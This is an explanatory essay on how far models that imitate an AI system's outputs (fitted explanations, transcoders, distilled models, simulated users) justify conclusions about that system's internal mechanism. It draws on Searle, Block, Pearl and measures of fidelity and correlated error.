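# When input-output surrogates of AI models support conclusions about their internal causes

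## Surrogates and the conclusions drawn from them

In research on artificial intelligence, a surrogate is a system that someone builds, trains or picks because its outputs match those of another system, the original. Researchers use surrogates when they have no access to the original's internals, when the original is too large to analyze or too expensive to run many times, or when it is a human being. They can measure how well the outputs match, and the result is called the surrogate's fidelity. It applies only to a stated quantity and a stated set of inputs, the query distribution. For example, if a surrogate agrees with its original on 98 percent of English questions, its fidelity on Thai questions is still unknown.

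Most people want that figure in order to learn something about the original, often about its mechanism, meaning the internal parts of a system and the causal relations among them that produce its outputs. Matching outputs are not enough to identify the mechanism. The essay *Gears vs Behavior*, from the forum LessWrong, describes two closed gearboxes, one with three gears and the other with five, whose wheels turn identically for every turn of the crank. A statistical model fitted to records of the crank and wheel, however accurate, will contain nothing that distinguishes one box from the other.

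### Five kinds of surrogate

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that combines several hundred variables. An analyst collects the model's decisions on ten thousand past applications and fits a simpler model to them, a decision tree five yes-or-no questions deep. People like the tree because they can read it, and they then tend to treat it as an account of the bank's model.

An open model can serve as a surrogate for a closed one without being fitted to it. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can inspect and change the model's internals, while the developer of a closed model sells access to the outputs and little else. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to study GPT-4o,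 a closed model from OpenAI. Qwen was the best open surrogate they had, though they had not trained it to copy GPT-4o.

A surrogate can also replace only part of a model. Most language models pass text through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers these components produce for a particular input are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change with every input. An MLP's activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement, called a transcoder, which takes the same input as the MLP and approximates its output using a large number of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and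 a person can often say what each one responds to. As Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, many published statements about the inside of language models are statements about such replacements.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer Anthropic model with transcoders. The patched model's top choice for the next word matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so easy cases did not inflate the score. The choice of measure matters because a transcoder can come close to the output of its own MLP and still do badly once it sits in the model and feeds the layers above. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls matching the MLP's output reconstruction and working inside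 the model replacement, and shows that the two can diverge.

Distillation produces a surrogate meant to be used rather than interpreted. A developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For instance, a few million answers from an assistant too large to run on a phone might be used to train a smaller version to answer similarly. Chlenski and colleagues group distillation, for which they cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors, with fitted explanations, since both give an approximation of another model that takes less computation. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's outputs but doesn't force it to compute them the same way.

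A surrogate can also stand in for a person. Recruiting customers to test each new version of a customer-service agent is slow and costly, so developers have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of these simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a user's request. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start than the people did and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

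### Four kinds of conclusion

What people go on to claim about the original can be any of the following, in rising order of what it asks of the evidence:

1. what the original will output;
2. which inputs its output depends on;
3. which internal parts produce the output;
4. what the original could do after further training or damage.

A surrogate that has agreed with its original on a large sample will probably keep agreeing on similar inputs, and for many purposes predicting outputs is enough. Problems arise with inputs unlike those in the sample, as in the gearbox essay, where all the data come from people turning the crank by hand and then somebody attaches a motor. With simulated users, the choice of surrogate also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which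 language model played the user.

Finding out what an output depends on requires changing the input and observing how the output changes. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and some providers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities. For example, a model might read a passage and a question about it, then give "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1. The difference between the two log-probabilities, the log-odds, is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.08. If deleting one sentence of the passage lowers "yes" to 0.5 and raises "no" to 0.4, the log-odds drop to 0.22. The attribution of that sentence, the change its removal causes, is 1.86. Another model might start with the same log-odds but change little after the deletion because its answer depended on a different sentence. In most of the model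 pairs that Chlenski and colleagues compared, the models agreed less on attributions than on answers, though the gap narrowed once the researchers sorted the questions by their correct answer.

Claims about internal parts need still more evidence. For a single prompt, researchers can make a model with replacement parts, called transcoders, match the original's activations and outputs exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the method. Researchers run the original once on the prompt, hold its attention patterns and normalization statistics fixed in the replacement model, and add a correction to each layer for the transcoder's error. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this match still does not guarantee the same mechanism. They are surely right, since the corrections would produce a perfect match even for a bad transcoder.

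A transcoder that is bad in this sense may not look bad. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports a test on a toy model of Boolean logic whose workings the experimenters knew beforehand. The toy model computed its result in several steps, each using the result of the one before. The transcoders could reproduce its behavior with a sum of single-step computations, and the usual training penalty, which favors having few active features, could push them towards this. An analyst who inferred the mechanism from the transcoder would have described a shallow circuit that the toy model did not contain.

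The hardest conclusions to draw from a surrogate are about what the original could do after further training or damage. The gearbox essay describes a box with a switch on top that disconnects the gears. Nobody has ever thrown the switch, so records of the crank and wheel contain no evidence of it. A language model may likewise have components that are inactive on every test prompt but matter a great deal after a week of further training, and another model with the same outputs today may lack them.

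### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Much of this ordering rests on a distinction from causal inference, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl sets out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The bottom layer of his hierarchy is association, P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. Sales records are enough to establish, for example, that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The middle layer is intervention, P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x instead of waiting for it to occur. Past sales alone are not enough to predict what would happen if the shop doubled its price, because earlier price rises came about under other conditions. The top layer is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different,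 such as whether this headache would have gone away without the aspirin. According to Pearl, answering a question at one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one.

Observing an AI model means reading logs of its inputs and outputs. An input intervention changes an input and records how the output changes, as with the deleted sentence. An internal intervention changes an internal state, for instance by setting an activation to zero, and records the output. Both interventions belong to Pearl's middle layer, but they act on different variables, and even many experiments on inputs do not amount to an experiment on internal states. Pearl's three layers therefore match the four kinds of conclusion only loosely. A forecast about further training, for example, is a claim about an intervention on the weights that nobody has yet carried out.

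Counterfactuals are easier to test in software than in people. Researchers can rerun a model on the same input, with the same weights and random seed but one activation changed, to see what that run would have produced. They cannot do this with a patient who has already taken an aspirin. The test requires access to the model's internals, which someone studying a closed original does not have. It also doesn't help with simulated users, because researchers can rerun only the surrogate, not the person.

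### A table and a program that add

An addition program illustrates the differences. It adds numbers the way children learn to on paper, column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. Someone runs it on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and stores the 10,000 results in a table. The program is the original and the table is its surrogate. The table's fidelity on this range is perfect by any measure of agreement.

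Ask both for 47+38. The program adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and the carried 1, and returns 85. The table returns the entry in row 47, column 38, which is also 85. Other requests separate them:

| Request | Program (original) | Table (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|
| 47+38 | 85 | 85 |
| 47+39, one input changed | 86 | 86 |
| 147+38 | 185 | no entry |
| 47+38 with the carry held at 0 | 75 | 85, since there is no carry to hold |

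Conclusions about the table's outputs also hold for the program on every pair in the range. So do conclusions about which inputs matter, because changing 38 to 39 gives another of the 10,000 pairs on which the two agree. Agreement is not guaranteed when an intervention takes the input outside the range. If someone deletes the 38, as they might delete a sentence from a prompt, the program may treat the blank as zero and return 47, but the table has no row or column for a blank. The table also has no entry for 147+38, which the program handles by continuing to a third column. Covering all pairs up to 999 would require adding 990,000 entries to the table.

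Findings about internal parts do not transfer between the program and the table. Holding the program's carry at 0 is an internal intervention, and it shows that the carry step produces the 8 in 85. The table has no part that corresponds to that step. Damage also affects the two differently. Without its carry, the program gets only 3,025 of the 10,000 sums right, those in which neither column reaches ten. Erasing one cell of the table removes one sum, and erasing row 47 removes a hundred. Someone could overwrite 6,975 cells to make the table imitate the damaged program, but they would have to know about the carry first. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, the table simulates the program but does not duplicate it.

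If the table is the original and the program is the surrogate, the errors are reversed. An analyst who knew only the program would expect the table to return three-digit sums that it cannot return, and would look for a carry step to disable when the table has none.

Real language models need not resemble either system. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, on prompts covering the same 10,000 pairs. For 36+59, their transcoder features suggested that the model uses two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the final digits, through features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. On this account, the model combines an estimate with a lookup table for single digits and does not carry column by column.

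A full table and a column program would both return 95, so the evidence for the two routes had to come from internal interventions. The team carried these out in the original model, not just in the surrogate that had suggested the routes. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model returned 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit that 9+9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, from 6+6, but the model returned 91. The team advises against reading too much into the digits.

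## Deciding whether a conclusion needs a simulation or a duplicate

The experiments on addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku were informative because the team could change activations inside the original model. Someone who has only a surrogate must decide beforehand whether it has to share just the original's outputs, its procedure too, or its physical make-up as well. Philosophers worked out most of these options decades before language models existed, while arguing about whether a computer that behaves like a person also thinks. Their distinctions apply to any surrogate, whatever one believes about minds.

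### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and the outgoing ones as answers. With a good enough rulebook, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument runs as follows:

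1. A person could carry out by hand a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does.
2. That person could do so without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program, even the right one, is not enough for understanding.

Searle assumes that certain causal features of the brain produce understanding. He concludes that an artificial system would have to duplicate those causal powers to understand, though it could perhaps do so in another material. A simulation needs only the right input and output and a program that turns one into the other. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle sees no reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

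Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that two systems could run the same program and only one of them understand. People often cite the room for a weaker claim, that equal outputs do not imply equal mechanisms. Searle acknowledges that different machines can produce the same outputs on different principles, but writes "that is not the point at all". His own claim is far more contested. His critics at Berkeley answered that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man in it does not. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still understand nothing. An analyst who wants to know whether a bank's loan model works like a small decision tree does not need to settle this dispute, because the weaker claim would hold even if Searle were wrong.

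### Same outputs, same procedure

The weaker claim rests on a distinction from the philosophy of psychology between weak and strong equivalence. Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) is an early source, and Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) were still debating the distinction in *Philosophy of Science*. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a discussion post archived at the University of Southampton, gives the version associated with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their inputs and outputs match, and strongly equivalent if their programs also match, whatever hardware they run on.

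Two programs can put names in alphabetical order by different methods. One finds the first name in the alphabet, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the rest. The other splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two. They are weakly equivalent because they return identical lists for every input, but they are not strongly equivalent because they use different procedures. On a thousand names, the first makes 499,500 comparisons and the second at most 8,977.

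Different procedures can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Matching outputs establish only that two systems share this mapping, so they do not entail that the systems use the same procedure.

Psychologists cared about this because they wanted explanations. Christopher Green reports Fodor's point that someone could "explain" how people answer questions by postulating a function that maps every question to its answer, but the explanation would be empty. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn (1998) makes a similar point about prediction. Physics predicts the acceleration of a person who falls off a building without explaining any of the person's psychology.

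Researchers have looked for evidence of procedure in other things a system does. *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (Dawson, 2022) lists three kinds: the relative complexity of tasks, errors, and intermediate states. The sorting programs illustrate the first and last. Doubling a list of a thousand names makes the first program take about four times as long and the second a little over twice as long. Interrupting the first program after ten rounds leaves the ten earliest names in order at the front, while interrupting the second leaves short sorted runs scattered through the list. Timing is less useful with language models, since a typical one does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is hard or easy.

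*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more pessimistic, arguing that no such evidence can decide between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state. Researchers can look for similar correlations in the activations of an open language model. They can't inspect the activations of a closed one, which arguably leaves them worse off than psychologists, who can scan a brain.

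"Same procedure" also has no fixed meaning until someone says what counts as a single step. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* separates the input-output mapping, the algorithm that calculates it, and the functional architecture, which supplies the algorithm's basic operations. If one machine has a built-in instruction for merging two lists and another has to merge them item by item, their procedures are the same at one level of description and different at a more detailed one.

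### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an extreme example of the gap between outputs and procedure. Block argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines programmers who write down every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three lines so far, picks one and types its fourth line.

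1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so the list is possible in principle.
2. A machine that searches the list has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types.
3. The machine has, as Block puts it, "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the thinking went into writing the list.
4. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

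Premise 3 is the one to dispute. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behavior counts against its intelligence, not the nature of its inner processes. That may be right about intelligence, but we still couldn't infer the machine's mechanism from its replies, because it looks them up, unlike a person.

Another objection is that the list would be too large to exist. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure Block calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he needs only logical possibility, since he is attacking a definition. But an analyst who wants to know how an actual system works can rule out a full list of conversations because of its size.

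Some people would amend the definition to require that intelligent systems avoid such explosive growth, but Block points out that this concedes his case, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the system. He does not require all intelligent systems to work alike. He describes Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and whose psychology turns out to be quite different from ours, and he calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

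### Language models and human language

These arguments came up again in a dispute over what language models can reveal about people. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that children learn grammar from so little speech that much of it must be innate. According to a reply by Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, he argues that language models learn grammar with a "relatively unconstrained" architecture, that methods for training them on small datasets will inevitably improve, and that learning without a built-in grammar is therefore viable. He also holds that the models amount to a theory of language.

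Kodner and colleagues answer that similar outcomes can come from different mechanisms, which they call multiple realizability. They illustrate this with a borrowed example similar to the two gearboxes, in which a digital clock and an analog clock look and behave alike. Jets and birds also both fly, but nobody infers from this that they are powered the same way.

Philosophers also use "multiple realizability" for one organization built in different materials, as when Searle imagines a program running on water pipes. Conclusions about a surrogate's procedure still transfer to the model if only the material differs, but not if the procedure itself differs, as it does between jets and birds.

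Kodner and colleagues give three reasons to think that language models and people use different procedures. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, while OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. Neuroscientists doubt that brains could use backpropagation, the method by which such models adjust their weights. And GPT-3 could access about 2,000 preceding tokens exactly, which no human working memory can do. Later models can access far more tokens.

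Different errors also count against a match. Children apply regular endings to irregular verbs, such as *feeled* for *felt*, in 5 to 10 percent of cases in the English, German and Spanish studies that Kodner and colleagues cite. They very rarely make the opposite mistake, such as *wang* for *winged* (0.2 percent in English). According to their review, neural networks since the 1980s have failed to reproduce this asymmetry, even when most of their answers were right.

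All this is strong evidence against inferring the human mechanism from a language model, and so against treating the model as a theory of human language. It is much weaker evidence against Piantadosi's other claim. A single system that learns grammar without innate rules refutes the view that no system can, however it works inside. In the same way, an airplane refutes the claim that heavy machines cannot fly, whether or not it works like a bird.

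Kodner and colleagues need their other objections to answer that claim, and some of those are good. Neural networks have built-in biases that researchers understand poorly. A model may also pass a grammar test by using a shortcut. For example, it could score perfectly on the subject-verb agreement items of BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs, by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. And no one had yet shown the same success with only as much data as a child gets.

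### Realization as the middle option

Some properties of an original carry over to anything with the same outputs. A simulated calculator that returns 12 for 3 × 4 has calculated 12, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Searle grants his desk adding machine "calculating capacities" but no understanding. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role rather than its material, think much of the mind resembles calculation in this respect. They need not accept Block's machine as a mind, however, because causal roles include the relations between internal states, and the machine's list of conversations has hardly any such relations.

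Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish simulations, realizations and duplicates. In a simulation, an outside observer reads the states of one system as standing for those of another, as meteorologists do with a weather model. A realization has the same causal organization as the original, whatever it is made of. A duplicate also has the same relevant physical constitution. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on causal organization, what matters is whether a system realizes that organization, so a simulation as such is not enough and a duplicate is unnecessary.

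Kanai and Ma also restrict what counts as a state. As Egan reports in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that every physical system implements every computation, because a clever enough observer can always relabel its states to fit. Kanai and Ma answer that in a realization the states must affect how the system itself behaves when someone perturbs it, which an observer's labels do not.

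Kanai and Ma use the example of a machine with two binary variables, x and y. At each step, the new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine outputs x. They compare three ways to build it: with two registers that it overwrites at every step, as an unfolded circuit with separate components for every step, and as a table of outputs for every input history. If x and y start at 0 and every input is 1, all three output 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

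Suppose an experimenter holds y at 0 after the first step. The machine with registers outputs 0 from then on. In the unfolded circuit, setting only the first of the later y components to 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. To match the register machine, the experimenter must set every later y component to 0. The table has no y to set. Kanai and Ma conclude that neither the circuit nor the table realizes the original's organization. This is hard to dispute for the table but less clear for the circuit, which determines the next y by the same rule as the registers. The circuit is therefore a good surrogate for conclusions about that rule, but not for conclusions about the component that persists from step to step.

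Exact realization is too strict a requirement for real systems, so Kanai and Ma propose an approximate version. They assume that a property changes by at most L times the difference in organization, for some constant L. If two systems' organizations differ by less than ε, the property then differs by less than Lε. This inequality follows directly from the assumption, so anyone using it has to justify L and choose a way to measure the difference, which they leave open. The switch on the gearbox is a small difference in organization that could have enormous effects, so L would have to be very large for properties that depend on it.

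Kanai and Ma reply to Searle that anyone who denies that a system understands must name the organization it lacks. Anyone who claims that a surrogate realizes its original has a burden too, and must name the parts of each that correspond.

### When a match raises the probability

None of this means that matching outputs are worthless as evidence. The faulty inference, as Kodner and colleagues describe it, goes: a good model of human cognition would behave like a person, this model behaves like a person, so it is a good model of human cognition. It fails as a deduction. Plenty of sound evidence has the same form, however. A patient with measles would have a rash, and a rash rightly makes a doctor think more of measles. How much more depends on how common rashes are without it. In the terms of Bayes' rule:

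posterior odds = prior odds × P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that two models use the same mechanism for some task. The models then agree on nearly all the answers, most of them correct. Competent systems tend to agree on correct answers however they work, so suppose such agreement has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanisms are the same and 0.6 if they differ. The agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance of a shared mechanism to only about 27 percent.

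Suppose instead that the models make the same peculiar mistakes, with a probability of 0.5 if they share a mechanism and 0.01 if they don't. The ratio is 50, and the probability that they share a mechanism rises to about 93 percent. But if both models trained on text that contains those mistakes, they could easily have learned them through different mechanisms. Raising 0.01 to 0.25 for that reason lowers the probability to 33 percent. Shared training makes a common mechanism more likely to begin with, but it also provides another explanation for the match.

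Inferring a shared mechanism is harder still when the surrogate was fitted to the original's outputs. Fitting would make almost any sufficiently flexible mechanism agree with the original on the inputs used, so the ratio is close to 1 and the match adds almost no evidence. In Block's analogy, a man plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play is no evidence of how he thinks about chess. Agreement is stronger evidence when neither system was fitted to the other, or when the inputs are far from those used in fitting.

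Shared design raises the prior odds that two systems which behave alike also have the same internal causes. Even Searle relies on it when he writes that people attribute mental states to apes and dogs because their behavior makes no sense otherwise and because they are visibly made of similar stuff, with eyes, noses and skin. He also agrees that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, until somebody learned that a formal program explained its behavior. Kodner and colleagues accept something similar when they write that a positive result supports a model that researchers already have outside reasons to find plausible. Two language models with the same architecture are much more likely at the outset to share internal causes than a language model and a child are.

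It also helps if few mechanisms could produce the behavior. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, so a pupil who gets twenty of them right without a calculator has not memorized the answers. She must be using some procedure, but it could be any of several. Limits on memory and time rule out Block's machine for the same reason. But these limits rule out only alternatives that someone has thought of, and few people would have thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku might add numbers by two routes before experiments suggested it.

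### What the surrogate must share

A conclusion about what the original will output requires only that the surrogate be weakly equivalent to it on the inputs in question. The surrogate's procedure is irrelevant, so a list of stored replies would do. If the conclusion extends to inputs on which nobody has compared the two, the analyst needs a reason to expect their outputs to match there too. Evidence that they share a procedure is one of the better reasons.

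A conclusion about which inputs matter requires weak equivalence over a larger set of inputs. The surrogate must match the original's outputs on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, but its internals still need not resemble the original's.

The surrogate must have the same organization as the original, at the level of detail the conclusion mentions, to support a conclusion about internal parts. Each part the analyst names must have a counterpart in the original, and changing either must have the corresponding effect. The hardware does not matter, so a circuit found on one company's chips is the same circuit on another's. Matching outputs can make such a correspondence more probable, within the limits above, but they are not a substitute for it.

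Predicting how a model will respond to further training or damage requires the closest match between the surrogate and the original. The surrogate must also share the parts of the original that are currently inactive, and it must change under training as the original would, which normally means having the same weights, learning rule and training data. For software, this is easier to meet than Searle's requirement of a brain's causal powers, because anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. Such a copy can serve as a duplicate for predicting the effect of another week of training, even if it runs on different chips. It can serve as one for predicting how a failing memory chip would corrupt the model's answers only if the hardware and number format also match.

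## Measuring how far the outputs match

Two systems are weakly equivalent only if they agree on every input, and hardly any surrogate meets that standard. In practice, researchers compare the surrogate with the model on a sample of inputs and report the percentage on which they agree. Agreement of 93 percent can be impressive or nearly worthless, depending on what counts as a match and how often two unrelated systems would agree anyway.

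### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of a surrogate's answers that match the original's, while accuracy is the share that are correct. Suppose the original gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A surrogate that copies all its answers, including the mistakes, has 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy. A surrogate that answers every question correctly has 100 percent accuracy but 90 percent fidelity. If a surrogate also gets 900 right but makes its 100 mistakes on different questions from the original, its accuracy is still 90 percent but its fidelity is 80 percent.

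The distinction comes from security research on model extraction, in which an attacker who can only query a model builds a copy of it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the two aims conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them and an accurate one should avoid them. Anyone drawing conclusions about the original needs fidelity. The paper calls two models functionally equivalent if they agree on all inputs, including inputs unlike the data they normally receive. This is the same property as weak equivalence.

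A fidelity of 100 percent is not always a sensible target. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original model's training data and all its training settings, but the best copy reached only 93.4 percent fidelity because training involves randomness. On that task, a surrogate with 93 percent fidelity would match the original about as closely as a retrained copy would.

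Language models usually sample their answers, so the original may answer the same question differently each time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models making rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the condition, while the errors of answers from different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60. Asking the original every question twice gives an analyst a similar benchmark for judging a surrogate.

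### Top answers and whole distributions

Most fidelity measures count how often the models' top answers match, which ignores how confident each model was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives two examples. If one model assigns two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another assigns them 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer as one that assigns 0.51 and 0.49, although the first is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing.

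The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole distributions. If the original gives output x the probability P(x) and the surrogate gives it Q(x), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is 0.0008 for the two nearly identical models and 0.62 for the certain original and the guessing surrogate, so it ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from comparing top answers. If the guessing model is instead the original and the certain model the surrogate, the divergence rises from 0.62 to 1.57, because it is large when the surrogate gives a low probability to something the original often outputs.

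Computing the divergence requires the probabilities of all possible outputs, and providers of closed models report only the highest few, if any. An analyst can estimate the rest by sampling the same prompt many times, but rare outputs will be missing from the sample. Averaging the divergence over prompts can also hide a few prompts on which the two models differ completely.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so they need another measure of closeness. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a file compressor. If two responses share phrasing and structure, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou corrected these distances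 for the mix of characters in each response and compared 38 models. Pairs with more distant responses to open-ended prompts tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was weak, averaging about −0.22, but negative on all ten. It doesn't establish how the models work, and Tieman and Markou write that "finite observations do not identify a unique mechanism".

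### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 95 percent of the time will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of inputs and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, so they agree on 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters, corrects for this. If the observed agreement is 93 percent,

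κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts. The 93 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.25.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two systems are alike than shared successes are. When the two classifiers agree on 93 percent of inputs, they are both right on 91.5 percent, barely more than the 90.25 percent expected if their errors were independent. They are both wrong on 1.5 percent, which is six times the expected 0.25 percent. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence if the two systems give the same wrong answer when several are available.

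Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use kappa to compare which inputs two systems get right and wrong, and call this measure error consistency. They used it to compare people with sixteen image-recognition networks. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks probably use very different strategies.

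Similar errors are not sufficient to show a shared strategy, and calling them necessary is a little too strong. Two pupils who both add column by column may slip at random on different sums, in which case their error consistency will be zero. The conclusion about images is safer, because people agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, so their errors were not just random slips.

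Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as a match. To avoid this, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products, which gives the chance that answers sampled from the two models would be the same. They average this over all questions and correct for accuracy much as kappa does. The resulting score, CAPA, helps show whether models make similar mistakes, but it can fail badly as a measure of fidelity. Suppose the original gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. A perfect copy then has an observed agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The formula expects the same agreement from independent models, so the perfect copy scores 0. The copy's KL divergence from the original is also 0, but on that measure 0 means a perfect match.

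### Errors that language models share

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 60 percent of the time across 71 models on four-option questions, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Across 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

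Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. For two Meta models, one of which was built on the other's base, the figure was 97 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. The match is strong evidence that the two are connected, but it doesn't show how.

More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.68. The interval is wide because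 each model got only about thirty pairs wrong. Among six leading models, including three from Google, the correlation hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each pair. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment does not identify the cause of the correlation.

Some shared errors come from faults in the test. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), all 17 models failed 188 finance questions, 141 of which lacked part of the context. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same answer to each of six questions and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in a format the grader did not accept, and in a third case the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models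 predicted about 8. The excess could come from faulty problems or from problems that are hard for every current model. But bad answer keys do not explain all shared errors. In the study of numerical estimates, removing items with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5 percent.

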